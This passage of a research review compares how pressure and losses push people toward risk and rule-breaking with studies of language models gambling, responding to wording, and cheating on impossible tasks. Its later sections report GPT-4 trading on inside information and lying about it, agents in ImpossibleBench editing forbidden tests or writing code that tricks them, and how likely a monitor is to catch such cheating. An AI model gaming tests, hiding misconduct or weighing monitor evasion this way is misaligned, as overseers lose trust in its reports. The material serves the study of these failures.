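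The sceptical evidence mainly concerns possible losses. The break-even effect concerns losses that people have already suffered, and the evidence from experienced people supports it. *Poker Player Behavior After Big Wins and Big Losses* studied experienced online players after hands in which they won or lost 1,000 dollars or more, and found that they played less cautiously after a big loss, apparently hoping for cards that would win the money back. Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, found that professional futures traders in Chicago often took more risk than usual in the afternoon after losing money in the morning. These traders also bought at higher prices and sold at lower ones than had just been available in the market, which suggests that they accepted worse terms to recover their losses.

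These players and traders were not assigned their losses at random. A poker player who has just lost a large pot may be tired or may be facing opponents who now play differently, and a trader may have learned something from the morning's prices. Laboratory experiments can rule out such differences, but their stakes are smaller and their participants have less practice.

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help much. Ruggeri et al. asked participants whether they had heard of loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Those who had were slightly less likely to choose as prospect theory predicts on 2 of the 13 pairs, with no reliable difference on the other 11.

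## Deadlines, targets and rule-breaking in people

"Pressure" can mean having little time, being on course to miss a target, or having a lot to lose. These often occur together, as when an exam candidate has ten minutes left, is heading for a score just below the pass mark, and will lose her place on the course if she fails. Each can also occur alone. A candidate who is far above the pass mark can still be rushed, and one who is failing a practice test can have all day and nothing to lose.

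In the models of threshold payoffs, the agent's choice depends only on the pass mark and the penalty for missing it. A deadline in those models limits the number of moves left, but the agent can think about each move for as long as it likes. If haste alone makes people reckless, the payoff can't be the explanation. Tests that send AI agents messages about deadlines also have to separate the effects of the payoff, the number of moves left and the time to think.

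### Less time to think

Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011), in *Tempus Fugit*, asked 176 students at the University of Amsterdam to make a series of choices between two bets. Some students had up to 60 seconds for each choice and typically took about six. The others had 4 seconds and typically took a little over two. Half of each group saw the average payoff of every bet. The experimenters paid out a few choices picked at random. A student who had run out of time on one of these received the worst outcome of either bet.

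| Share of choices in which students preferred | Ample time | 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A sure gain to a bet with the same average | 74% | 72% |
| A sure loss to a bet with the same average | 47% | 60% |
| A bet that might end in a gain to a smaller average loss, averages hidden | 28% | 47% |
| The same, averages shown | 10% | 41% |

Hurrying did not change how much risk students took when they could only gain. When they could only lose, it made them more cautious, which suggests that haste does not simply make people reckless.

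The last two rows describe choices between a bet that always lost money and one with some chance of a gain. For example, students could lose €14 with probability 0.4 and €5 otherwise, or lose €14 with probability 0.8 and gain €4 otherwise. The second bet is riskier and €1.80 worse on average. Hurried students chose bets like the second much more often. They also more often chose a certain gain over a bet with a better average but a small chance of a loss.

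Kocher and colleagues think that people in a hurry stop weighing the amounts and look mainly at the chance of finishing above zero. This would explain both findings. It resembles the break-even effect, except that these students had not yet lost anything. Careless clicking could account for part of the change, because students choosing at random would take the worse bet half the time. But haste did not push choices between gains towards 50%, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. The published version, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), reports the same pattern from two experiments.

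None of these students had a rule to break. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied behaviour closer to misconduct by testing whether people in a hurry neglect someone who may need help. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and record a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. An assistant had told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some that the people in the other building were ready for them, and some that they were already late.

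Five of the eight students with time to spare offered help, as did 10 of the 22 in the middle group and one of the 10 who were late. The experiment also tested whether the topic of the students' talk affected how many helped. Among those about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, 53% offered help, compared with 29% of those who were to speak about careers. With so few students, that difference could be due to chance.

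Darley and Batson offer two explanations for why hurried students walked past. One is that many didn't realise as they passed the man that he might need help, although almost all of them mentioned this in interviews afterwards. The other is that some seem to have decided not to stop because the experimenter was relying on them to be somewhere else. These students arrived looking anxious. Only the first explanation is about having less time to think. The late students also believed that they had already missed an appointment, so the instruction changed more than the time available. Walking past a stranger is also not a gamble. The experiment is good evidence that hurry makes people neglect a duty, but it doesn't show that hurry makes them take bad bets or break rules.

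### A target just out of reach

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested the effect of targets on 154 undergraduates, who made words from seven letters in seven one-minute rounds. The researchers told one group to do their best. They gave a second group a goal of nine words a round, which only about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. The third group had the same goal and earned 2 dollars for each round in which they met it.

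The participants then checked their own work against a dictionary and reported, for each round, whether they had made at least nine valid words. They had at least 25 minutes for this, and the experimenters left the room. Participants put their workbooks and reports in separate sealed boxes, so they had reason to think that nobody could compare the two. But the last set of letters was different for each person, which let the researchers match each workbook to its report.

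| | Do your best | Goal | Goal with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| Average share of missed rounds reported as successes | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| The same, for rounds with exactly eight valid words | 15% | 34% | 48% |

Some of these reports must have been honest mistakes. A participant who wrote nine words, one of them invalid, could easily overlook the error, which may be why even the group without a goal overstated 15% of the rounds with eight valid words. But honest mistakes should include understatements as well as overstatements. Participants with a goal claimed unearned successes more often than they overlooked real ones, while participants without a goal did both about equally often.

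People were most likely to lie when they narrowly missed the goal. Participants who overstated their results in some rounds and admitted missing the goal in others averaged 7.5 valid words when they lied and 5 when they told the truth. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify to oneself, and that narrowly missing a goal is more painful than missing it by a lot. The weightlifters who took the most risk were likewise a few places short of a medal.

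More than two thirds of the participants in the paid group never overstated their results, although a model based only on payoffs would predict that they would all claim the money for every round. Each false claim was worth 2 dollars whether a participant had made eight words or two, and there was no punishment. Everyone also took exactly the money that matched their claims, except one person who kept an extra dollar for a round that they had reported as a miss.

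The lies were closer to looting than to gambling, because participants believed they could not be caught. The experiment therefore shows that a missed target can cause people to break a rule, but not that it makes them take a risk to do so.

Real-world records can show traces of the same behaviour. Suppose 100 firms are about to report profits one cent a share below analysts' forecasts, and another 100 are one cent above. If 30 of the first group adjust their accounts to reach the forecast, the records will show 70 narrow misses and 130 results at or just above the forecast. Schweitzer and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser of firms that managed their earnings to get past such thresholds, and research on schools that left some groups of students out of their test results to raise the pass rate. A surplus of results just above a threshold doesn't prove that anyone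 broke a rule, though, because a firm can also close a small gap by working harder or making legal accounting choices.

In the early 1990s Sears, an American chain of department stores, set difficult goals for the staff who advised customers on car repairs. Regulators in California found that its repair shops had done unnecessary work 90% of the time, and the company's chairman admitted that the goals had contributed to what he called mistakes. But we don't know how often the same shops would have done unnecessary work without the goals.

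### The cost of missing the target

The word experiment also provides a little evidence about penalties. Participants in the paid group received all 14 dollars at the start and had to hand back 2 dollars for every round they missed, which is close to a fine. On average, they overstated their performance in 13% of the rounds they missed, compared with 8% for participants with an unpaid goal, a difference that could be due to chance. The unpaid goal also increased lying, although the evidence for this is weaker than for the paid goal.

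*Motivated to disengage*, a later paper on commitment to goals, argues, unlike earlier work, that the rewards for reaching a goal do not fully explain why people behave unethically to get there. Schweitzer and colleagues found that people who said they were more committed to the goal made more valid words but were no more likely to overstate their results. How people behave when they could lose 2 dollars is weak evidence of how they behave when they could lose their job. The evidence on large penalties comes mostly from inquiries into accidents.

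### The Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth in February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examines whether pressure to meet a launch schedule contributed.

The International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA risked losing the support of the White House and Congress for expanding it. To win back their trust, NASA planned to launch an important section of the station on 19 February 2004. By late 2002, this meant preparing and launching ten shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. To save time, managers planned to work through holidays and add a third shift of workers. They also skipped or postponed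 some tests they had previously called requirements. They still expected to be one or two months late.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank on another shuttle flight. NASA had formally classed each earlier loss it noticed from this part as an anomaly, which meant the problem had to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers gave the tank's engineers an ordinary task, and its due date slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's.

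Senior NASA managers told the Board there had been no undue pressure to meet the date. Workers in the shuttle and station programmes disagreed, and the Board found the workers more convincing. But it concluded only that the schedule "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes.

The main rival explanation is habit. Foam had hit shuttles since the first flight in 1981, and with each safe landing, engineers and managers came to see it as a repair job rather than a danger. By 1992, long before anyone chose the 2004 date, NASA had already launched a shuttle before closing an anomaly about foam. After the shuttle Challenger was destroyed in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman described similar reasoning by managers, who took earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence that the seals were safe. He estimated the chance of failure at about 1%. At that rate, 25 flights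 in a row would succeed 78% of the time, so a good record was weak evidence of safety. But Feynman also thought the schedule played a part, because engineers who could not work fast enough found reasons to relax the standards.

NASA changed how it classified the foam loss when the schedule was tightest, but this is weak evidence that schedule pressure caused the change. NASA had noticed only three earlier losses from that part of the tank, so there are few earlier decisions to compare this one with, and managers had been growing less concerned about foam for years.

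The Board writes that people who accept many small risks to meet a schedule eventually lose track of the total and are "in fact, gambling". NASA's case does not fit the definition of gambling for resurrection used here. NASA was behind on a target that mattered to it, but it still had much to lose, since losing a crew was far worse than launching late. The managers also believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle. Their decision was closer to a simple error, although the schedule may have made the error harder to notice.

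### Surveys of people at work

Unlike accident inquiries, surveys cover many people who never had an accident. ACP's *Time Pressure* (2023), a safety handout from an American clean-energy trade body, describes Nepal and colleagues' 2006 survey of construction workers. Most respondents agreed that schedule pressure affected their work, and the main harms they named were defects and jobs done in the wrong order. Workers under high pressure also tended to lose the motivation to finish on time.

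Other results are mixed. *Analyzing the impact of psychological capital and work pressure* cites research by Nahrgang and colleagues that links heavy demands and scarce resources to poorer compliance with safety rules, but describes the findings on work pressure as inconsistent. In *Association of safety climate with safety performance in pre-hospital emergency health services*, ambulance staff reported that their work was sometimes too urgent for them to take precautions. The paper also cites studies that found no effect of pressure on safety behaviour.

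Surveys cannot easily separate the three kinds of pressure, because a worker who reports a lot of it may be short of time, behind on a target or afraid of being dismissed. An ambulance worker who skips a precaution to reach a patient sooner is also more like the hurried students at Princeton than like a colleague who skips it to avoid a reprimand. Pressure can also lead to mistakes, which are different from decisions to break a rule. *Study on Factors That Influence Human Errors* cites an experiment in which assembly workers made more mistakes as time pressure increased.

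Among targets, haste and severe penalties, the causal evidence for rule-breaking is strongest for targets that people are about to miss, because Schweitzer and colleagues controlled who had a goal and gave everyone plenty of time to report honestly. However, that evidence comes from a single experiment with small stakes. Haste clearly changes what people choose and notice, but the experiments on it did not give people a rule to break. The evidence that a severe penalty for missing a target leads people to break rules comes mostly from reconstructions of accidents, where people faced the penalty together with a target and a shortage of time.

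## Language models offered losing bets

A language model playing a laboratory game has no money or job to lose. If it keeps betting when the best plan is to stop, the cause must be its training, the prompt or a mistake about the odds. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a slot machine. The paper uses "addiction-like" only to describe patterns of play and does not claim that a model feels craving.

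### The slot machine

Each model started with 100 dollars and decided in every round whether to bet or stop. A bet paid three times the stake with probability 0.3, so each dollar staked returned 90 cents on average and the best plan was to stop immediately. Every bet was 10 dollars in one version, while in the other the model chose a stake between 5 and 100 dollars, up to what it had left.

The researchers also varied the prompt with five optional additions: an instruction to the model to set its own target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. They ran each of the 32 combinations 50 times, for a total of 1,600 games per model and version of the game.

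| Model | Bankrupt, 10-dollar bets | Bankrupt, chosen stakes | Average chosen stake | Average rounds, chosen stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 | 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 | 3.9 |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 | 27.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 | 7.7 |

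Every model went bankrupt more often when it chose its own stakes. Bankruptcy rates for 10-dollar bets were low partly because a player with 100 dollars must lose at least ten such bets to go bankrupt, and the models played between two and nine rounds on average.

The models also went bankrupt in different ways. Gemini-2.5-Flash lost everything on its first bet in 320 of its 769 bankrupt games, so in those games it had no earlier loss to chase. LLaMA-3.1-8B usually went bankrupt slowly. It staked a total of about 570 dollars per game and lost about 60, close to the 10% that the machine takes on average.

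### The stake after a loss

After a loss, the share of the balance that models staked rose by 58% on average when they chose the stake and by 10% when every bet was 10 dollars. The share rises after a loss even if the stake stays the same, because the balance is smaller, so a rise does not by itself show loss chasing. A 10-dollar bet is 10% of a 100-dollar balance and, after a loss, 11.1% of the remaining 90 dollars. That is a rise of 11%, which accounts for the whole rise with fixed bets. The effect is larger for larger stakes. A player who loses 35 of 100 dollars and stakes 35 again raises the share by 54%.

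The measure also counts any fall in the share as zero. Suppose a model picks 10 or 20 dollars at random and its balance hardly changes. The share doubles in a quarter of the rounds and halves in another quarter, but because the halvings count as zero, the average rise is 25%. Models that chose their stakes also showed an average rise of 28% after a win, and some of that may be this kind of random variation.

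Lee and colleagues acknowledge the arithmetic problem, so they describe the measure as growing exposure to risk after a loss rather than growing bets. They also found that the gap between the two versions persisted over runs of one to five losses. That comparison doesn't remove the arithmetic effect, because larger stakes shrink the balance faster in a long run of losses too.

A separate experiment on LLaMA-3.1-8B avoids the problem by looking at bankruptcy alone and adding one freedom at a time.

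| Who sets the stake | Bankrupt | Average rounds | Average stake | Bet again after first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game, at $70 | 2% | 1.0 | $67.80 | 18% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% | 1.9 | $36.60 | 45% |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% | 15.9 | $30.90 | 100% |
| The model, every round, up to $100 | 80% | 15.1 | $31.10 | 100% |

Bankruptcy rises sharply only when the model can change its stake after each result. Lee and colleagues conclude that this freedom is harmful because loss chasing happens when the model chooses its next stake. But the model staked least per round in the games it lost most often, and it always bet again after a first loss. The option of a smaller bet may have kept it playing. A player who has lost 70 of 100 dollars in the first version can only stake the remaining 30 or leave, but in the third version can continue with 5. The experiment is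 good evidence that the model keeps playing a losing game after a loss, but weaker evidence that it raises its bets to win the money back.

Three of the commercial models showed a similar pattern when the prompt included all five additions and both versions of the game had the same maximum bet. Averaged over the three, the bankruptcy rate was between 7 and 45 percentage points higher when the model could bet any amount up to the maximum than when it had to bet the maximum. With a maximum of 70 dollars, Gemini-2.5-Flash went bankrupt in 62% of games when it chose its stakes and in 20% when it had to bet the maximum. When it chose, its bets were smaller, but it played about twice as many rounds.

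### A target of the model's own

In a second game, models could leave with their money or choose among three gambles with different levels of risk. For the two open-weight models (LLaMA and Gemma, whose parameters are public), the gambles paid 1.8 times the stake with probability 0.5, 3.6 times with probability 0.25 or 9 times with probability 0.1. The expected loss on each was 10% of the stake.

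Asking the models to set their own target raised bankruptcy from about 19% to 36% across all six. They also chose the widest gamble more often, in 38–42% of decisions compared with 26–32%. Telling them to maximise their reward had no such effect on bankruptcy. The increase came almost entirely from the four commercial models, as bankruptcy rose by only 2 points in the two open-weight models, which could be due to chance.

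A target is a threshold, so some of this extra risk is optimal in the models of bold play. Suppose a player uses bold play to turn 100 dollars into 200, with no limit on the stake. The player succeeds about 46% of the time with the widest gamble and 43% with the narrowest, because the wide gamble needs smaller stakes and the player loses less to the 10% charge.

However, a player who cares only about reaching a fixed target would stop there, and the models often didn't. Counting only explicitly stated targets, models raised their target during play in 25–37% of games with the goal prompt and almost never without it. Some of the commercial models raised the target after reaching it. The prompt therefore seems to have given the models a goal but no firm reason to stop at it.

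### How much depends on the prompt

In four of the models, the bankruptcy rate when they chose their own stakes rose from 11.5% with no prompt additions to 59% with all five. Stating both the payout and the chance of winning lowered the rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points compared with other prompts that had the same number of additions. Many models kept playing even though they had enough information to work out that the game loses money.

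Lee and colleagues got a larger improvement by telling the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. Across five models, the gap in bankruptcy rates between games with chosen stakes and games with fixed stakes fell from 22 percentage points to 8. The gap almost disappeared for Gemma-2-9B and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but LLaMA-3.1-8B still went bankrupt in 47% of games with chosen stakes. Simple error therefore explains part of the behaviour, but not why LLaMA kept betting.

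Lee and colleagues tested for imitation by putting a worked example in the prompt, showing either a cautious player or one who raised the stakes. They tried six pairings of a commercial model with a betting rule. The example clearly changed the bankruptcy rate in only one, where Gemini's rate rose from 21% to 52%. An error in the examples made the escalating player look more successful, which may account for part of the increase. They conclude that imitation explains little of the gap. However, they tested only copying from the prompt, and a model could still be imitating casino stories in its training text.

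### A direction that moves the wager

Language models process text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called its state. Lee and colleagues looked in these states for a direction that controls how much a model bets. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers that can be added to a state or removed from it. They could look for one only in LLaMA and Gemma.

The researchers first estimated how much a model would usually stake at a given balance and round, so that the arithmetic rise in the share staked would not distort the result. They then averaged the model's internal state over the quarter of rounds with the boldest bets relative to that estimate, and subtracted the average over the most cautious quarter. Adding the resulting direction to six consecutive layers raised the stake by more than random directions of the same size did. Removing it lowered the average share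 staked from 6.6% to 2.8% on Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% on LLaMA. On Gemma, adding the direction had a somewhat larger effect after a loss than after a win.

The researchers had also trained a tool to predict risky betting from a small set of features in the states. In the slot machine, it explained about 6% of the variation in the loss-chasing measure on Gemma and 11% on LLaMA. Pushing the states along the tool's direction did not change the stake. The researchers take this as evidence that the direction that predicts risky betting differs from the one that sets the bet. But on Gemma, fitting the same prediction to the raw states gave a direction that did change the stake, so the small set of features may be why the first direction had no effect.

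We would expect any network that chooses bets to have a direction for betting more. The experiment shows that researchers can adjust the behaviour from inside the network, which could help control it. It does not show why the model bets more after a loss, and nothing in the method ties the direction to a state such as desperation. Directions built on one game carried over only partly to the others. On Gemma, they succeeded in 7 of 10 planned tests, below the researchers' pass mark of 8.

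### When wording changes the choice

Other studies offer models a single choice between a sure loss and a gamble, like those in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models four scenarios with 600 units at risk, such as 600 people facing a disease. The safe option saved a third of the units. The gamble saved all or none, and its average outcome was usually the same as the safe option's or slightly worse. Each scenario had one version worded as units saved and another as units lost.

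Before choosing, a model could read up to four of seven cards with more information about the options. The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option when the wording was about losses.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
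| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Reading more reduced the effect in most models but didn't reliably remove it. The cards mostly gave reasons against the gamble, so some of the reduction may have come from pushing models towards the safe option rather than making them less sensitive to wording.

With cards, most of the remaining effect in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one scenario, a disease that will kill 400 people for certain. It closely resembles the "Asian disease" problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981 and that textbooks and papers have repeated since. The models may have been recalling the usual answer, although Chandramouli and Gernand note that the explicit mention of deaths could also explain the result. Without cards, the effect differed between paraphrases of the same scenarios by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

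A group of 198 students also received the original scenarios and cards. Students who opened no cards or one chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios, a gap of about 19 points before the percentages were rounded. Every model had a larger gap without cards, but we can't conclude that the models were more easily swayed, because the students saw each topic in only one wording, always saw the loss scenarios last and decided for themselves how many cards to open.

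In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared models and people more closely by offering the same pairs of bets to 20 models and 360 people. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always chose the option with the better average outcome, whether the bets were worded as gains or losses. Conversational models, which answer directly, were more sensitive to the wording than people were. Neither group closely resembled people. Among open-weight models, versions trained for mathematical reasoning behaved like the reasoning models, and their ordinary counterparts behaved like the conversational ones.

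Reasoning models are less consistent when the bet is presented as a story. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025), five models chose between a safe, a moderate and a risky option with the same average outcome. They chose the safe tactic 89% of the time when a team was tied near the end of a championship game, and the riskiest 86% of the time when it trailed by 15 points. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, switched almost as sharply as the others.

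This result looks like gambling for resurrection, but the risky tactic had only a 25% chance of stopping the opponent from gaining 2 more points, and a team 15 points behind would still lose even if it worked. The prompt described the tactic as an all-out attack to keep the game from becoming unwinnable, which suggests the familiar sports story of a trailing team attacking.

Payne's other scenarios support this reading. In a story about changing careers, the models did the reverse, choosing the safe option 87% of the time when facing losses and 42% when facing gains. In a business merger scenario, the wording made almost no difference. In a maritime crisis scenario, the threat of losses moved many choices from negotiation to a moderately risky response, but almost never to the riskiest one. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices as plain mathematics, the effect of losses disappeared.

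A persona can have an even larger effect than a scenario. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play a slot machine as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The rich character played 1.1 rounds on average and the poor one 37.4, out of a maximum of 50. The model may simply have followed its role, although Dubedy presents the result as prospect theory appearing without instruction. The prompt told the rich character to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, and the poor one to take calculated risks to improve its situation. The poor character's own estimate of the risk also hardly changed from round to round, which gives no sign of a growing reaction to losses.

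### Newer models and longer games

The slot-machine study used small or older models, and its results may not carry over to stronger ones. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered gambles with stated odds to nine models trained to follow instructions. GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the better average payoff and at most 10% of the time when it had the worse one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 84% and 11% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o-mini, which was also in the slot-machine study, took the gamble 54% of the time when it had the worse average payoff.

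The models also weighed losses only slightly more than gains, if at all. Marks and Vollberg estimated that the ratio of the weight on losses to the weight on gains was between 0.88 and 1.59, compared with about 2 for people. When asked to rate how each outcome would feel, most models rated a gain as more intense than an equal loss, the opposite of what loss aversion would suggest. These ratings did not reliably predict the models' choices better than the sums of money did. The two models retested in a second task, about stock trades, also usually chose the option with the better average.

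Most of these were separate bets in which the model had not fallen behind. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) ran a longer simulation that gave agents money to bet on a season of English Premier League football. The agents saw real bookmakers' odds and could build forecasting models from past results. Their reward was the growth in the logarithm of their money, which Kelly's rule maximises, so the scoring did not favour desperate bets.

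Every model lost money on average, and several went bankrupt in some runs. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%. The rules required at least one bet on each of the 120 match days but allowed penny bets, so an agent that found no advantage over the bookmakers could have kept almost all of its £220. Grady and colleagues found that the agents adapted poorly after failures and didn't allow enough for errors in their own forecasts.

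The overall losses and bankruptcies in these games fit overconfidence as well as they fit loss chasing, because an agent that overestimates its advantage will bet too much whether it is ahead or behind. To find loss chasing, we would have to compare the same agent's stakes before and after a loss, at similar estimated odds.

### What the experiments can exclude

Without a target, the slot machine game does not meet the second condition of the four-part test, because each dollar lost reduces the final balance and nobody else covers it. Limited liability and a pass mark therefore can't explain why models keep playing it. A target that a model sets for itself adds a threshold, which could explain riskier gambles but not why models raise their targets.

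A gambling habit learned from outcome-based reinforcement might carry over into a game that doesn't reward gambling. The results of Ge and colleagues give some evidence against a general habit, since the models trained for mathematical reasoning followed average payoffs most closely, and developers often train such models by rewarding correct final answers. But a bet with stated odds resembles a maths problem with one right answer, so a model could solve it correctly and still take a bad risk on a task it is about to fail.

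The psychological explanation has little direct support. The newer models showed weak loss aversion, and the feelings they reported did not reliably predict their choices. A model could still have learned from human writing to treat its starting balance as a reference point, without feeling anything. In that case, the psychological explanation and imitation would predict nearly the same choices.

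Imitation fits the reversals between scenarios best, especially since the effect of losses vanished when Payne removed the story. It also fits the case of a model playing a poor gambler for 37 rounds. Whether it explains LLaMA's persistence at the slot machine is harder to tell, because the researchers did not run the game on the version trained only to predict text.

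## Tests of AI agents on impossible or pressured tasks

While a model playing a slot machine can choose only whether to bet and how much, an agent failing at a task can keep trying, report that it is stuck, or break a rule. Researchers test which option agents choose by giving them tasks that cannot be completed within the rules.

In an early demonstration from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated share portfolio. Its manager demanded better results, and its searches for good trades failed. It then received a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 often traded on the tip, although its instructions made clear that management disapproved of insider trading, and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. It did this less often when the researchers reduced the pressure.

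Inside information about a takeover makes a trade safer, because a company's share price usually jumps when it announces that it is being bought. The agent's main risk was being caught. If it considered that risk, it resembles the failing student who cheats because an honest attempt would fail anyway. If it didn't, trading on the tip was closer to looting, since the gain looked certain. Most of the later tests raise the same question of whether the agent considered the risk of being caught.

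### Programming tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of programming tasks in which a pass is evidence of cheating. A programming task usually has a written description of what the program should do and tests that check its answers. The researchers altered the tests to conflict with the description. In some tasks they changed one expected answer so that, for example, a function for recognising prime numbers would pass only if it rejected 7. In others they kept the correct test and added one that expected a different answer from the same input, so that no consistent program could pass both.

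The study used both versions of 103 hard contest problems, each solved by writing a single function, and of 349 repairs to real software with many files. For the repairs, it excluded any altered test that the known correct solution or the unrepaired software could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests, submit up to ten times and see which tests had failed. They were instructed not to change the tests, and to stop if the tests contradicted the description.

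The table shows how often GPT-5 passed, and therefore cheated, under different conditions.

| Task | Altered tests | Instructions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | One changed answer | Strict | 76% |
| Software repairs | Contradictory | Strict | 54% |
| Software repairs | Contradictory | Looser | 66% |
| Software repairs | Contradictory | Strict, with a way to stop | 9% |
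| Contest problems | One changed answer | Strict | 2.9% |
| Contest problems | Contradictory | Loose | 92% |
| Contest problems | Contradictory | Strict | 1% |

On repair tasks with contradictory tests and strict instructions, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. The average over eight models was 38%, and GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. More capable models generally had higher rates, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rate counts only successful cheating, so stronger models may have higher rates partly because their attempts succeed more often.

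The agents cheated in four main ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, although their instructions explicitly forbade it. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and wrote programs that exploited them. GPT-5 once created an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Other programs counted how many times a test had called them and changed their output on the second call, or recognised a test's exact input and returned the expected output.

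None of these ways of cheating is much of a gamble. An agent that can run the tests can check that its trick works before it submits, and the agents faced no penalty for cheating. Without cheating, they were certain to fail. An agent that cared only about passing would therefore cheat whenever it could find a way, just as an owner who can safely take money out of a failing thrift has no need to gamble.

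Cheating would become a gamble if a monitor could catch it and the agent were then penalized. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read records of the attempts and flag any cheating. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42–65% on software repairs. Suppose an agent will score 0 unless it cheats, an undetected cheat scores 1, and a detected one incurs a penalty instead. Cheating then has the higher expected score unless the penalty exceeds the chance of escaping divided by the chance of being caught. That threshold is 0.16 when the monitor catches 86% of cheats, 0.54 at 65% and 1.38 at 42%.

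### Repeated failure and task difficulty

If agents cheat because they are failing, they should cheat more after more failures. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across models from 33% to 38% on repairs with contradictory tests. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat once legitimate attempts have failed. But extra submissions also give an agent more chances to get a cheat working, and they raised the pass rate on unaltered repairs from 80% to 83%. Agents with one submission could also have run the tests first and seen their programs fail. The 5-point rise is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of failure.

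Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on harder tasks but found more on repairs that had been easier before the tests were altered. This does not contradict the idea of gambling for resurrection, because the altered tests made an honest pass impossible on every task. The tasks still differed in how much work cheating took, since an agent has to understand a complicated program before it can fool the program's tests.

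### Clear instructions and a way to stop

Some apparent cheating may be an attempt to obey conflicting instructions. Under the loosest wording, agents were told to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible. A second wording dropped the demand to pass the tests but did not cover what to do if the tests were wrong. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the contradictory contest problems under both wordings. Under the strictest wording, agents were told to stop and point out any faulty tests, and not to shape their code to fit them. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Performance on the ordinary problems did not differ significantly across the four wordings the researchers tried.

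GPT-5's behaviour on the contest problems therefore depended mostly on how clearly the prompt ranked the description above the tests. The strict wording may also have reduced cheating by hinting at what the researchers were looking for. Ambiguity explains less of the cheating on the software repairs, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time even when told to stop. That prompt was still ambiguous, though, because it also advised agents to study the feedback from failed tests and try again.

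When a software repair test is altered to expect a different answer, the change is also easier to mistake for a real requirement. One task description asked for a database program to stop relying on some outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and said it was keeping the program compatible with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Contradictory tests leave less room for misunderstanding, which may be one reason GPT-5 cheated less on them.

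In the standard setup, agents had to continue for a fixed number of turns, even if they stopped and explained the problem. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for a person to intervene. On the repairs with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the ordinary repairs fell slightly.

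An agent that aimed only to pass would not use the exit, because it doesn't lead to a pass. GPT-5 and o3 used it often enough to suggest that much of their cheating came from having no accepted way to fail honestly. The offer also signaled that the task might contain errors, so it may have worked partly as a clearer instruction. Claude Opus 4.1's response suggests that an exit alone is not enough for every model.

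Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored ordinary performance. Read-only access worked particularly well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing the tests, but it did not stop programs that exploited the tests without editing them.

### A safe tool that always fails

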